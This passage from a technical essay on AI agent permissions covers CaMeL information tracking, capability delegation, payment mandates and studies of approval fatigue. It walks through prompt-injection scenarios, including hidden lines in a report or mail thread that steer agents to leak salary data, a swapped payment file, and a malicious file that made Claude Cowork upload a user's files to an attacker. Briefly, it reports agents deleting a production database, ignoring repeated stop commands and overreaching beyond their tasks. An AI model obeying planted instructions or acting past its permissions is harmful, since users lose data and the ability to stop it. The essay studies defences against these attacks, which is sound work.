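Developers also have to classify operations by their effects, because their names can be misleading. A rule against commands called "delete" would not have stopped Replit's agent. Prisma, which makes database software, warns that commands such as `db push` update a database to match the structure described in the code and delete any data that no longer fits.

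With a draft, the agent edits a copy and the user decides whether to accept the changes. Polaris's copies of documents would have worked as drafts if its synchronizer had held changes back until the user accepted them. Drafts rely on the user to find the agent's mistakes. A list of changed lines helps after a small correction, but if the agent has reorganized the whole ledger, nearly every line is different and one wrong amount is hard to spot.

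Undo lets the agent act immediately and the user repair the damage later. Lemkin recovered the database only by ignoring the agent's advice, as Vanlightly points out. The platform should therefore keep the backups out of the agent's reach and show the user directly what they can restore. But a rollback discards everything since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits, according to the Replit guide that The Stack quotes. Someone also has to notice the damage in time, because Replit permanently deletes a removed live database after seven days.

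Undo is of little use for email, beyond the few minutes for which a mail program can hold a message back.

### CaMeL, which tracks where data may go

Information-flow tracking attaches restrictions to data and enforces them wherever the data goes. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies it to AI agents. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, a conventional program that carries out a plan. If the user asks for the report from last week's thread to go to Jo, CaMeL could work like this:

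1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the mailbox, and writes a short program. The program finds the thread, extracts the name of the report, opens that file and sends it to Jo.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planning model never sees the messages.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the thread and returns the report's name. The interpreter labels this value with its source and with who may read it.
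4. The interpreter tracks which values depend on which others, so a summary of the salary spreadsheet keeps the spreadsheet's restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

A hidden line in the thread can mislead the second model, but it can't add an email to the program. It can at most change a value, for example by getting the model to return the name of the salary spreadsheet. The program would then try to send that file to Jo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that blocks private data from going to a recipient who isn't authorized to read it. If the spreadsheet's label lists only the user and Sam as readers, this policy stops the message, even though the agent can read the spreadsheet and write to Jo.

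CaMeL helps less with the other two cases. If the label lets Jo read the whole report, the policy also lets the paragraph about layoffs through. A wrong revenue figure doesn't break any rule about where data may go. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that CaMeL also assumes tools work as described.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a harder case. A user asks an agent to make the payment specified in a file, but an attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The user deliberately let the file determine the payment. A rule that blocked the attacker's request would also block a genuine bill, because both come from the same untrusted file.

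Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL labels a variable when private data makes the program change it, but not when private data makes the program skip a change. A program could therefore change a variable unless an account balance is high, then send an email that depends on the variable and so reveals whether the balance is high. An attacker would first have to get such code into the plan, which CaMeL's division of labour makes difficult.

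### What CaMeL costs

Turning on CaMeL's policies can stop an agent from doing much of its work. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of 16 simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo. Turning on the policies reduced successful runs from 32 of 48 to 18 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 of 48 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. The policies blocked the attack in every run that finished, but CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks even without them, because the planning model never reads the attacker's text. The figures are rough because there were so few tasks, but the drop is large.

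Garby and colleagues' own agent avoids most of this loss because its plan can list in advance the untrusted data it will rely on. With GPT-5.2, the agent succeeded in 36 of 48 runs. Across three models, attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both involving the replaced payment file.

In the latest results, from October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems of several agents that each ran CaMeL with its policies turned off. On professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. On a separate test with planted instructions, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

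Most of that improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On these figures, a user of a current model gives up a noticeable amount of useful work to stop attacks that rarely succeed. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attacks adapted to a particular model succeed more often than this fixed set. The tradeoff makes more sense for an agent that handles salaries or payments than for one that sorts newsletters.

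CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), partly because the planning model has to write a whole program. Its policies check each call only when the program reaches it, so a long job can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks some rules against the plan before anything runs, and has the planning model repair a plan that breaks them.

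According to Michael and Roesner, CaMeL's designers fix its policies, and nobody has yet extended it to let individual users set their own. A picker could partly fill this gap. When the user selects the report and Jo together, the platform could add Jo to the report's list of permitted readers and leave the salary spreadsheet's list alone. The comparison of staff costs with revenue would still need an exception, because the staff-cost total comes from the spreadsheet. The user would have to decide whether Jo may see that one number.

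## Passing designated authority to further agents

After the user picks the quarterly report and Jo's address in a trusted window, the assistant might ask an editing agent to summarize the report. The editing agent might then ask a mail agent to send the report and the summary to Jo. The user chose the file and the recipient but not the other two agents, and may not know they exist. What each agent passes to the next determines whether the user's choice still limits what happens.

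### Three agents using one account

The simplest arrangement lets all three agents use the user's account. The assistant has an access token, a string that the file and mail services accept as proof of permission, and passes it on unchanged. Cerbos' *Multi-hop delegation for AI agents, and how the consent chain gets lost* calls this blind token forwarding and describes it as easy to build but unsafe.

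Suppose someone has hidden a line in the report saying that a stranger needs the salary spreadsheet. The editing agent reads the line, opens the spreadsheet and asks the mail agent to send it to the stranger. The mail agent, which never reads the hidden line, gets an ordinary request that the token permits, from another agent working for the same user. The user's two picks didn't prevent this, because the token's permissions never depended on them.

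*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci, Caballero and colleagues), an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, compares this to telling a friend your personal entry code for a nightclub. You can't shut the friend out without changing your own code, and the club can't tell which of you came in. The report calls this impersonation. In the errand, it would mean that the log shows the user emailing the salaries to a stranger. In a true delegation, the giver can withdraw the permission without changing their own access, and the record shows who used it.

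The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, forbids servers from accepting tokens that were not issued for them, which rules out simply forwarding a token. But Bucci and colleagues expect these servers to rely on a longer-lived identity, such as the user's, because agents come and go too quickly for anyone to maintain access lists of them.

### The same errand with narrowed capabilities

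With capabilities, the user's two picks could let the assistant read the report and send one message to Jo. Each agent then passes on what the next one needs:

| Agent | Files it can read | Mail it can send | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Quarterly report | One message to Jo | 5:00 pm |
| Editing agent | Quarterly report | The same message to Jo | 3:00 pm |
| Mail agent | Report and finished summary | The same message to Jo | 2:45 pm |

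Passing on less authority than one holds is called attenuation. Here the set of permissions shrinks at each step, and no agent can pass on a permission it lacks. Neither the editing agent nor the mail agent has a capability for the salary spreadsheet or the stranger's address, so neither can use them even if the editing agent obeys the hidden line. The editing agent can still put a false figure in the summary, which the mail agent will send to Jo.

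The editing agent needs permission to write to Jo only because it delegates to the mail agent. If the assistant delegated to both agents directly, the editing agent would need no permission to send mail. How a developer arranges the chain therefore affects how much authority each agent holds.

A grant ends at its expiry time unless it is revoked earlier. An assistant that has given an editing agent access to a report should be able to revoke that access without losing its own. Because grants expire, the service that checks them needs to keep a record of a revoked grant only until its expiry time. Revocation can't take back text the editing agent has already read or messages it has already sent.

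If the mail agent misuses its grant, the user can trace the problem back through the chain, starting with the assistant, whose records lead to the editing agent, whose records lead to the mail agent. The user doesn't have to know every agent in advance. But as Bucci and colleagues point out, an agent that exists for a few seconds can't be the responsible party, so a person or company has to answer for it.

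Signed certificates are one way to build such a chain. Each agent signs a certificate that names the next agent's key and states the narrower permission, and the mail service checks every link before it sends anything. An agent can sign a certificate offline. With an opaque token, which is a random string, the agent has to ask a server to exchange the token for a narrower one, but the mail service can check the new token faster than a chain of certificates.

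Both methods depend on secrets, and nobody knows whether an AI agent can keep one. Alan Karp, who edited the foundation's draft and co-wrote the SCoopFS paper, proposes that a conventional program hold the secrets instead and use them at the agent's request, after checking that the request is allowed. In the strictest version, the agent could reach other agents and services only through this program. The program would play much the same role as a powerbox, but without needing a person present to make a selection.

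### Stiegler's seven properties

Marc Stiegler, CapDesk's main developer, studied what makes sharing work in the physical world. *Rich Sharing and Personal Channels* (2012) retells a story of Karp's about this. Stiegler has an emergency and asks Karp to park Stiegler's car in Karp's garage. Karp can't, so he asks a neighbour to do it and to get the garage key from Karp's son. Nobody finds this strange, but the same arrangement for copying a file between computers sounds absurd because computers have no reasonable way to do it.

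The 2012 account lists six properties of such sharing. Bucci and colleagues attribute seven to Stiegler, listing revocation separately. The table applies them to the errand.

| Property | What it requires | One shared account | Narrowed capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Delegating without undue delay | Yes | Yes |
| Attenuated | Sharing only part of a permission | No | Yes |
| Chained | Passing on a delegated permission | Only by sharing the token | Yes |
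| Composable | Using grants from different sources in one request | Yes, within the account | Yes, including combinations nobody wanted |
| Revocable | Withdrawing a delegation | Only from all the agents at once | Yes, for future use |
| Accountable | Assigning a responsible party to each delegation | No | Yes, if someone answers for each agent |
| Cross-organization | Working between organizations that don't trust each other | Only by giving outsiders the token | Yes, if each service accepts the grants |

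Composability is both useful and risky. The neighbour needs both Stiegler's car and Karp's garage, and the mail agent needs both a file and an address. But suppose Sam in finance has given the same mail agent the salary spreadsheet to send to an accountant. The agent then has Sam's spreadsheet and the user's permission to write to Jo, so it can send the salaries to Jo. This is the same unwanted pairing of files and recipients, but here neither person could have noticed it, because neither knew what the other had granted.

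Bob Wyman raised this objection in a mailing-list exchange with Karp (2025), warning that a delegate could combine two people's grants to do something neither intended. Karp replied to several of Wyman's proposed conditions that a grant can list the exact objects it covers, and that the service checking it can enforce further rules. Such a rule could stop the mail agent, but only if someone thinks of it beforehand. Bucci and colleagues describe a more general precaution: fixing the set of permissions when a job starts, and combining them with others only when someone does so deliberately.

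A grant that covers many files also brings back the confused deputy problem. If the editing agent has one capability for the whole Finance folder, it has to name the file it wants separately. Bucci and colleagues say the holder should first make itself a narrower grant for the one file and use that.

The user might prefer to forbid the assistant from passing the report on. Bucci and colleagues advise against such bans, because an agent can get around them by lending its credentials or by relaying another agent's requests as its own. The records would then not show who did what. A ban can work only where something controls all of an agent's communication, as Karp's strictest proposal would.

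The last property is the hardest to support with existing services. Many of them can check only the requester's identity, so an outside editing agent needs an account they recognize, even if it holds a valid grant.

### EnTrust follows a command through several programs

Designers can also leave programs' permissions unchanged and trace each request back to the person. *EnTrust* (Petracca, Sun and colleagues, 2019) does this on a modified version of Android. AWare and access control gadgets deal with the program that receives the user's press, but a voice assistant often hands the command to another app. Of 69 Android system programs the team examined, 10 sometimes sent requests that any app registered to handle them could answer.

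Suppose the user says "take a selfie" to Google Assistant:

1. EnTrust records the command and the program that received it.
2. Google Assistant hands the job to a camera app, and EnTrust records the handoff.
3. The camera app requests the camera. EnTrust traces the request back through the handoff to the command.
4. If the user has already approved this exact path, EnTrust allows the request. Otherwise it asks, naming the programs involved and what the last one wants to do.

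If the camera app also requests the microphone and location, EnTrust includes them in the prompt. It blocks any sensor request that it can't trace to a command or press from the user.

Two commands arriving close together could make the path ambiguous. EnTrust therefore delays later events until the program has handled the first or 150 milliseconds have passed. In the team's measurements, programs responded to a person's input within 22 milliseconds, and inputs to the same program came at least 211 milliseconds apart.

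In a laboratory study, 60 people in four groups of 15 used either EnTrust or Android's usual system of asking for permission at first use. The researchers told one group on each system that attacks were possible. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | First use, no warning | First use, warned | EnTrust, no warning | EnTrust, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant saves a note and secretly captures the screen | 87% | 53% | 20% | 0% |
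| A camera app takes a selfie and also records sound and location | 80% | 47% | 13% | 0% |
| A camera app intercepts a banking command and photographs the cheque | 67% | 53% | 7% | 0% |

People who had been warned and used ordinary Android refused every malicious request they saw, yet about half the attacks on them succeeded. They had already approved the same app for a harmless task, so Android didn't prompt them again. This is good evidence that the attacks succeeded because Android reused a broad approval, and not just because people clicked carelessly. EnTrust prompted everyone because the new command created a new path.

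Seeing the path didn't always help. The one EnTrust user who let the camera app photograph the cheque remarked that two apps had asked for the camera but approved both requests.

Nine other people used EnTrust for a week. They made no more decisions for ordinary apps than under the usual method, but three or four for each voice assistant instead of one. They made all of these decisions in the first 72 hours. The study was too small and short to show whether people would keep reading the prompts. A mistaken approval stays in force for that path until it expires or the user corrects it.

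EnTrust would be hard to apply to the errand with Jo. Like AWare's bindings, its paths leave out files and recipients. EnTrust also can't hold back everything else for the minutes an AI agent may work before it makes a request. The paths in the field study were simple, with one handoff in 87% of them and never more than two. Agents that choose their helpers as they go would keep creating new paths and new prompts. A capability avoids the guesswork about timing because the mail agent must present the grant with its request.

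### What a person signs when an agent pays

The most developed designs for signed grants are for payments. Suppose the user wants the assistant to have the report printed and bound for at most $40. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, the specification of a Google system, uses signed records called mandates, one for the order and another for the payment.

If the user is present, the assistant finds a print shop and prepares the order. A trusted screen shows the user the final order and payment, and the user signs both. This is per-action approval because the assistant chose the shop. The shop and the payment companies can check the user's signature.

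If the user will be away, they sign "open" mandates, which give the assistant standing permission within limits such as the type of item and the maximum price. The mandates name the assistant's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them just by copying them, and they should last only as long as the task needs. The assistant later fills in the order and signs it with its own key. The shop checks that the order is the one it offered and fits the user's limits, and the company supplying the payment details checks the payment.

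AP2 requires ordinary code, not a language model, to run these checks and the trusted screen. But the assistant writes the text that the user signs, so if it misreads $40 as $400, the screen will show $400 and the user has to catch the mistake.

The AP2 specification says that one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but leaves this outside its current scope. If the assistant hired a specialist printing agent, AP2 would have no defined way to show that the user's limits still applied to that agent. Companies are already building products for payments between agents, and Mastercard's *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026) advertises one.

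Agents make real purchases. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Birch (2026) reports that Visa announced live agent transactions in July 2026 with more than 30 European card issuers and merchants, and that Mastercard says all its European issuers can now handle agent payments. The payments didn't necessarily carry a signed statement of the user's limits. Birch notes that registering an agent with a card network doesn't by itself give portable proof of what its owner authorized.

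Agent payments are live, but signed grants of authority are at an earlier stage. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks didn't routinely exchange information about what the consumer had authorized as of October, and EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, was still developing a way to do it. Mastercard and Google have introduced Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard planned to build into its agent payment service. The FIDO Alliance explains that Verifiable Intent starts with a biometric check and ties the consumer's identity and instructions to the resulting transaction.

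### A budget shared between agents

A signed limit doesn't by itself stop an agent from spending the money twice. AP2 forbids the shopping agent from presenting a second open mandate unless the first was rejected, but this rule relies on the agent to comply.

*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) combines the signed grant with a shared record of what agents have spent. The grant states the permitted actions, the budget, the holder and the expiry time. In the draft's example, an agent that buys supplies may spend up to $2,500 within 24 hours. The software reserves the money in the shared record before each purchase and refuses any purchase that would exceed the balance. If a connection failure makes it unclear whether a payment went through, the software records the money as spent.

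Delegation moves part of the budget instead of copying it. If the purchasing agent gives a printing agent $500, it has $2,000 left. The printing agent's grant can't allow more actions or last longer than the original. The budget limit holds only if every agent uses the same record. That would be difficult to maintain between companies that don't trust each other, and one of Stiegler's requirements is that delegation work between such companies.

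The grant also has to specify one of two kinds of revocation. Under "direct" revocation, cancelling the purchasing agent's grant leaves the printing agent free to spend its $500, while under "cascade" revocation the printing agent loses its authority too. A user who presses Stop probably expects cascade revocation, but a company might choose direct revocation so that cancelling one agent's grant doesn't leave other agents' work unfinished.

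Schrock's draft is experimental, and other proposals overlap with it. An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft for a Principal Agent Protocol (2026) starts each chain of signed mandates with a human. Another IETF draft (2026) proposes short-lived grants and a fixed limit on how long revocation can take to reach other organizations. The IETF treats such drafts as work in progress, and each expires after six months unless renewed. The drafts show that designers agree on many of the parts, but services may still not accept one another's grants.

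### A valid chain and an unforeseen use

A chain of signatures proves where authority came from, but not that the person who granted it foresaw how the last agent in the chain would use it. Inckot (2026), in *Who's Driving?*, points out that even a properly limited token doesn't record why the user granted it, so a misled sub-agent with permission to send email can leak data without exceeding that permission.

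Bucci and colleagues give an example that involves no attacker. A user who wants to avoid late fees lets an agent move money to pay bills, and the agent puts the money into a risky investment. Every signature is valid and the user technically authorized the transfer, but the user did not intend to invest the money.

Supporters of delegation can reply that people also hand over work without foreseeing each step. The neighbour who parks Stiegler's car may take a route that Stiegler wouldn't have chosen. The person handing over the work needs a limit on the possible damage, a way to stop the work and someone to hold responsible.

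Capabilities can limit what further agents do if the first grant is narrow. An agent that can pay only the electricity and telephone companies can't buy an investment, however many agents it delegates to. A $2,500 budget for "supplies" allows far more unexpected purchases, and signatures further down the chain don't narrow that range.

The reply is weaker on responsibility. Bucci and colleagues concede that tracking responsibility has little practical benefit when nobody can punish the agent, and that blaming the person who wrote a harmless request seems unfair. If a company has accepted liability for its agent, a record still helps to settle a dispute because it can show what limits the user signed and whether the agent stayed within them.

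Under Schrock's draft, a signed grant isn't evidence that a human reviewed each later action. A service can therefore demand a separate human approval tied to the exact purchase, even when the agent requesting it is several steps down the chain. The person then sees the purchase before it happens, but someone has to reach them and wait for an answer.

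## Human attention as agents take more actions

Requiring human approval protects the user only if someone reads each request before approving it. People who answer many requests tend to stop reading them, and an agent that does more work produces more requests. Designation seems to avoid this problem, because the user picks a target once and the agent can use it many times. How much attention this saves depends on how many of the agent's targets the user can supply.

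### When oversight is meaningful

For this comparison, a person's oversight of an agent is meaningful if they can tell what they are authorizing, can refuse it, and do refuse some of what they should.

Many approval prompts don't make clear what they authorize. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was an approval prompt that showed a command without its effect on the files. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever is in the script. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop helps only if they can independently see what is happening in it.

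A person can refuse an action only if the software waits for an answer. Summer Yue told OpenClaw to stop three times, with no effect. Some systems let people change an action as well as refuse it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control to a person, who edits the details of the action before it runs. The user could then replace a wrong address with Jo's.

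Someone who approves every action adds delay but no protection. Judging whether people refuse the right actions requires knowing which ones they should refuse. An experimenter can determine this from the task the person was supposed to supervise. In everyday use, there is rarely a record of which actions should have been refused, so published approval rates are hard to interpret.

### Forty calls and seven targets

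Suppose the user asks the agent to update the quarterly report from three other files and send it to Jo. The request names five targets: the report, the three files and Jo. While working, the agent finds two more targets, a spreadsheet that one of the files refers to and Sam in finance, the only person who can supply a missing figure. The agent makes 40 tool calls because it opens, edits and rereads the same files many times.

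With per-action approval, the user makes 40 decisions. With designation, the user picks the five known targets in a trusted window while making the request, instead of naming them in words. The agent then needs the user to choose only two more things, the spreadsheet and Sam's address.

If a task has *T* targets and the agent finds a share *s* of them, designation needs *s* × *T* further choices, while per-action approval needs one decision for each of the *C* calls. The saving disappears when *s* × *T* equals *C*. That can't happen with seven targets and 40 calls, because finding every target would require only seven choices. The saving shrinks when the agent finds more targets and makes fewer calls on each.

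| Task with 40 calls | Targets | Found by the agent | Further choices | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the report and send it to Jo | 7 | 2 (29%) | 2 | 40 |
| The same job from a vague request | 7 | 7 (100%) | 7 | 40 |
| Collect figures from many files | 20 | 15 (75%) | 15 | 40 |
| File 40 letters, five of them chosen by the user | 40 | 35 (88%) | 35 | 40 |
| Archive 40 messages the agent selects | 40 | 40 (100%) | 40 | 40 |

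Picking may also take longer than clicking "Allow". If it takes twice as long, picking no longer saves time once the agent finds 20 targets.

The example is about the size of a real coding session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt led to about ten actions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change. If the agent found 80% of the targets in the example, designation would need about six further choices instead of two. This estimate is rough because the 80% also covers decisions such as what code to write.

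A comparison with 40 approvals overstates the benefit of designation, though, because few coding agents ask about every call. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox and needed no approval, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. At that rate, a task with 40 calls produces about three prompts, so designation saves nothing once the agent finds three targets. Codex needs so few prompts because the user has already given it standing permission to work in a folder. A fair comparison therefore has to include what each agent may do without asking.

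### Approval fatigue

In 2012, Felt and colleagues called human attention "a shared, finite resource". The habit of clicking through one warning carries over to others that look similar, so one program's needless prompts can make people less careful with another's. With AI agents, this loss of care is called approval fatigue, and the Singapore Consensus reports that Perplexity and Anthropic identify it as a core vulnerability.

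Approval rates for coding agents are very high. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. These figures don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most of the commands are safe. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, also approved 713 of the 720 actions it checked. The same Claude Code users, however, rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, and although someone may reject a plan just to get a better one, they have to read it first.

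Anthropic also had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding job in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

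Anthropic published this study in support of making its reviewer the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so people may do better with their own files. But the decline during a session is hard to explain that way, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the only problem.

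Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what fatigue would do to an approval system. The model assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then gets less reliable. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching one is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

A reviewer with a capacity of ten would catch every dangerous action in the first ten prompts, but would have only a 40% chance of catching one at the fortieth. Turan ran the model on 125 difficult agent actions, which an automatic guard either allowed or sent to the reviewer. With a capacity of 50, the safest setting sent 72% of actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action went to the reviewer. This result comes from a simulation and follows from the assumption that reviewers catch less as prompts accumulate. The simulation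 also assumes that the reviewer catches everything at the start, which the Anthropic study contradicts.

Developers' own accounts fit the pattern. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were judging themselves. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

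Many people respond to the prompts by turning them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Others had written rules that allowed any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything. In 80 of the 290 reports of harm to files, the user had set the agent to approve its actions automatically. A system that asks too often can therefore leave the agent with more standing permission than one that asks less.

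People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, experienced users do so about twice as often, but they also interrupt the agent more while it works. They watch for signs that it has gone off course instead of checking each step. This works only if someone is watching, and interrupting the agent does little about a message it has already sent.

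### Yan's test of rules written in advance

People who tire of deciding case by case could instead decide once, in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assigned tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 scripted actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

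The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Per-action approval:** 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- **Model review:** for 44 people, a language model had allowed eight of the actions beforehand and left ten for the person to decide. All seven overreach actions were among the ten.
- **User-written rules:** 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. The system then applied their rules.

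Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount.

| | Per-action approval | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

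The participants who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because most of their rules put off the decision. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". An "ask" rule meant they had to decide during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

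People were reluctant to commit to a firm rule on private information. None of the required actions involved private information, so "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no useful ones. Yet only 10 of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Keeping the decision open may have seemed sensible, since they couldn't know what would come up that day. But when the assistant asked to read private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed.

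Yan doesn't establish why people who wrote rules approved more. They saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask", so the most cautious people, who chose "never", are missing from the 66.8%. That can't explain the whole gap, because even counting the actions that "never" blocked, 60% of all overreach went ahead under the rules, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three arrangements, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much they blocked.

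Fatigue doesn't explain the result either. The participants who answered the most prompts refused the most overreach, though 18 prompts in a short session may be too few to tire anyone. These participants also did far better than the testers in Anthropic's study. Yan's prompts named the recipient or amount in ordinary words, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Coding agents, by contrast, show commands, of which perhaps one in a hundred is dangerous.

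The study has several limits. It was a simulation of about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake. Yan initially assigned people at random but later recruited some only for the group that wrote rules. Among the people recruited before that, the rules did even worse, though only 16 of them had written any. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from per-action approval remained reliable but the difference from model review did not. The rules were very broad, and more specific ones might have led people to commit themselves more often.

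In this study, overreach means any action outside the assigned task, including actions the user wouldn't regret. All 31 people whose rules led to a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, so some approvals were probably for help the user welcomed. It is harder to say this of reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

### No direct test of designation

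None of Yan's three groups used designation, and nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people supervise an AI agent by picking its targets. AC4A comes closest, with its permissions for particular parts of a calendar, but Sharma and Grossman didn't test it on users. Michael and Roesner's survey of permission systems has no category for picking a target in a trusted window.

Yan's results could support either side. Under designation, the assistant could not have read private messages after a single click on "Allow", because the user would have had to choose which messages to share. Choosing takes more effort, so people who don't care much about the result might not bother. But the assistant could still have opened the picker, and people who approve most of what an agent asks for may also pick most of what it asks for. Adding a fourth group to Yan's simulated day would help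 settle this. In that group, the assistant would start with no access and have to open a picker for anything the user hadn't supplied, and researchers would count how often people picked something only because the assistant had opened the picker.

### What each way of saving attention gives back

Designers can reduce the number of choices further, but most of the methods restore some standing permission.

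| Method | What the person decides | What the agent can then choose alone |
|---|---|---|
| One list of several items | Each item, all at the same time | Nothing outside the list |
| Scheduled grant | The targets and the times | How to use those targets at those times |
| Whole folder | The folder | Any file in it, including later ones |
| Budget | An amount or a number | The targets, up to the limit |
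| Model review | The task | Anything the reviewing model allows |

The agent could finish searching, then present everything it found in one list. In the worked example, the user would tick the spreadsheet and Sam's address together and be interrupted once instead of twice. This restores no standing permission beyond the items on the list, though the agent needs some access to search. This approach fails when the agent has to open one item to learn about the next. A long list also encourages people to tick everything. If the agent has already ticked the boxes, the user is back to approving its choices.

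A scheduled grant, first proposed for access control gadgets, reintroduces very little standing permission if the user can name the targets in advance, as with the Friday report to Jo. But a user who schedules access to a whole mailbox has given standing permission for the mailbox, even if it applies only on Fridays.

Coding agents have saved the most attention by letting people choose a whole folder instead of making separate choices about what's inside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code, introduced in October 2025, that lets the agent write inside its workspace but blocks the network by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. People seem comfortable with such limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81.3% said they were more likely to grant access if its scope was clearly bounded.

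Everything inside the folder a user selects is still exposed. Claude Cowork could reach only that folder and a short list of internet addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's key to an Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by blocking requests that carry any key other than the user's. Cowork can also make a folder read-only or prevent deletion, which reduces the possible damage without requiring more decisions from the user.

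**Budgets.** A budget limits how much an agent can do and lets it choose the targets. This works well for money, because a user who allows $40 for printing can lose at most $40, but it works badly for information. A budget of three extra files would cover the linked spreadsheet in the worked example without asking the user again, but a hidden line in the report could make the agent use it on the salary file. One message to a stranger can do all the harm, so limiting an agent to ten messages gives little protection.

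Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data. If a user keeps approving messages to Jo, for example, the system could offer a rule that allows messages to Jo but still requires approval for new recipients. This would be standing permission for a single recipient. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the person wants. A rule based on those approvals would then make choices permanent that the user made only because they were tired. It would be safer to have the user pick Jo from the address book when accepting the rule.

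**Model review** saves the most attention and restores the most standing permission. The agent can request any action its account allows, and a second model approves or denies it. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied seven of the 720 actions. Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Anthropic made its version the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its other apps.

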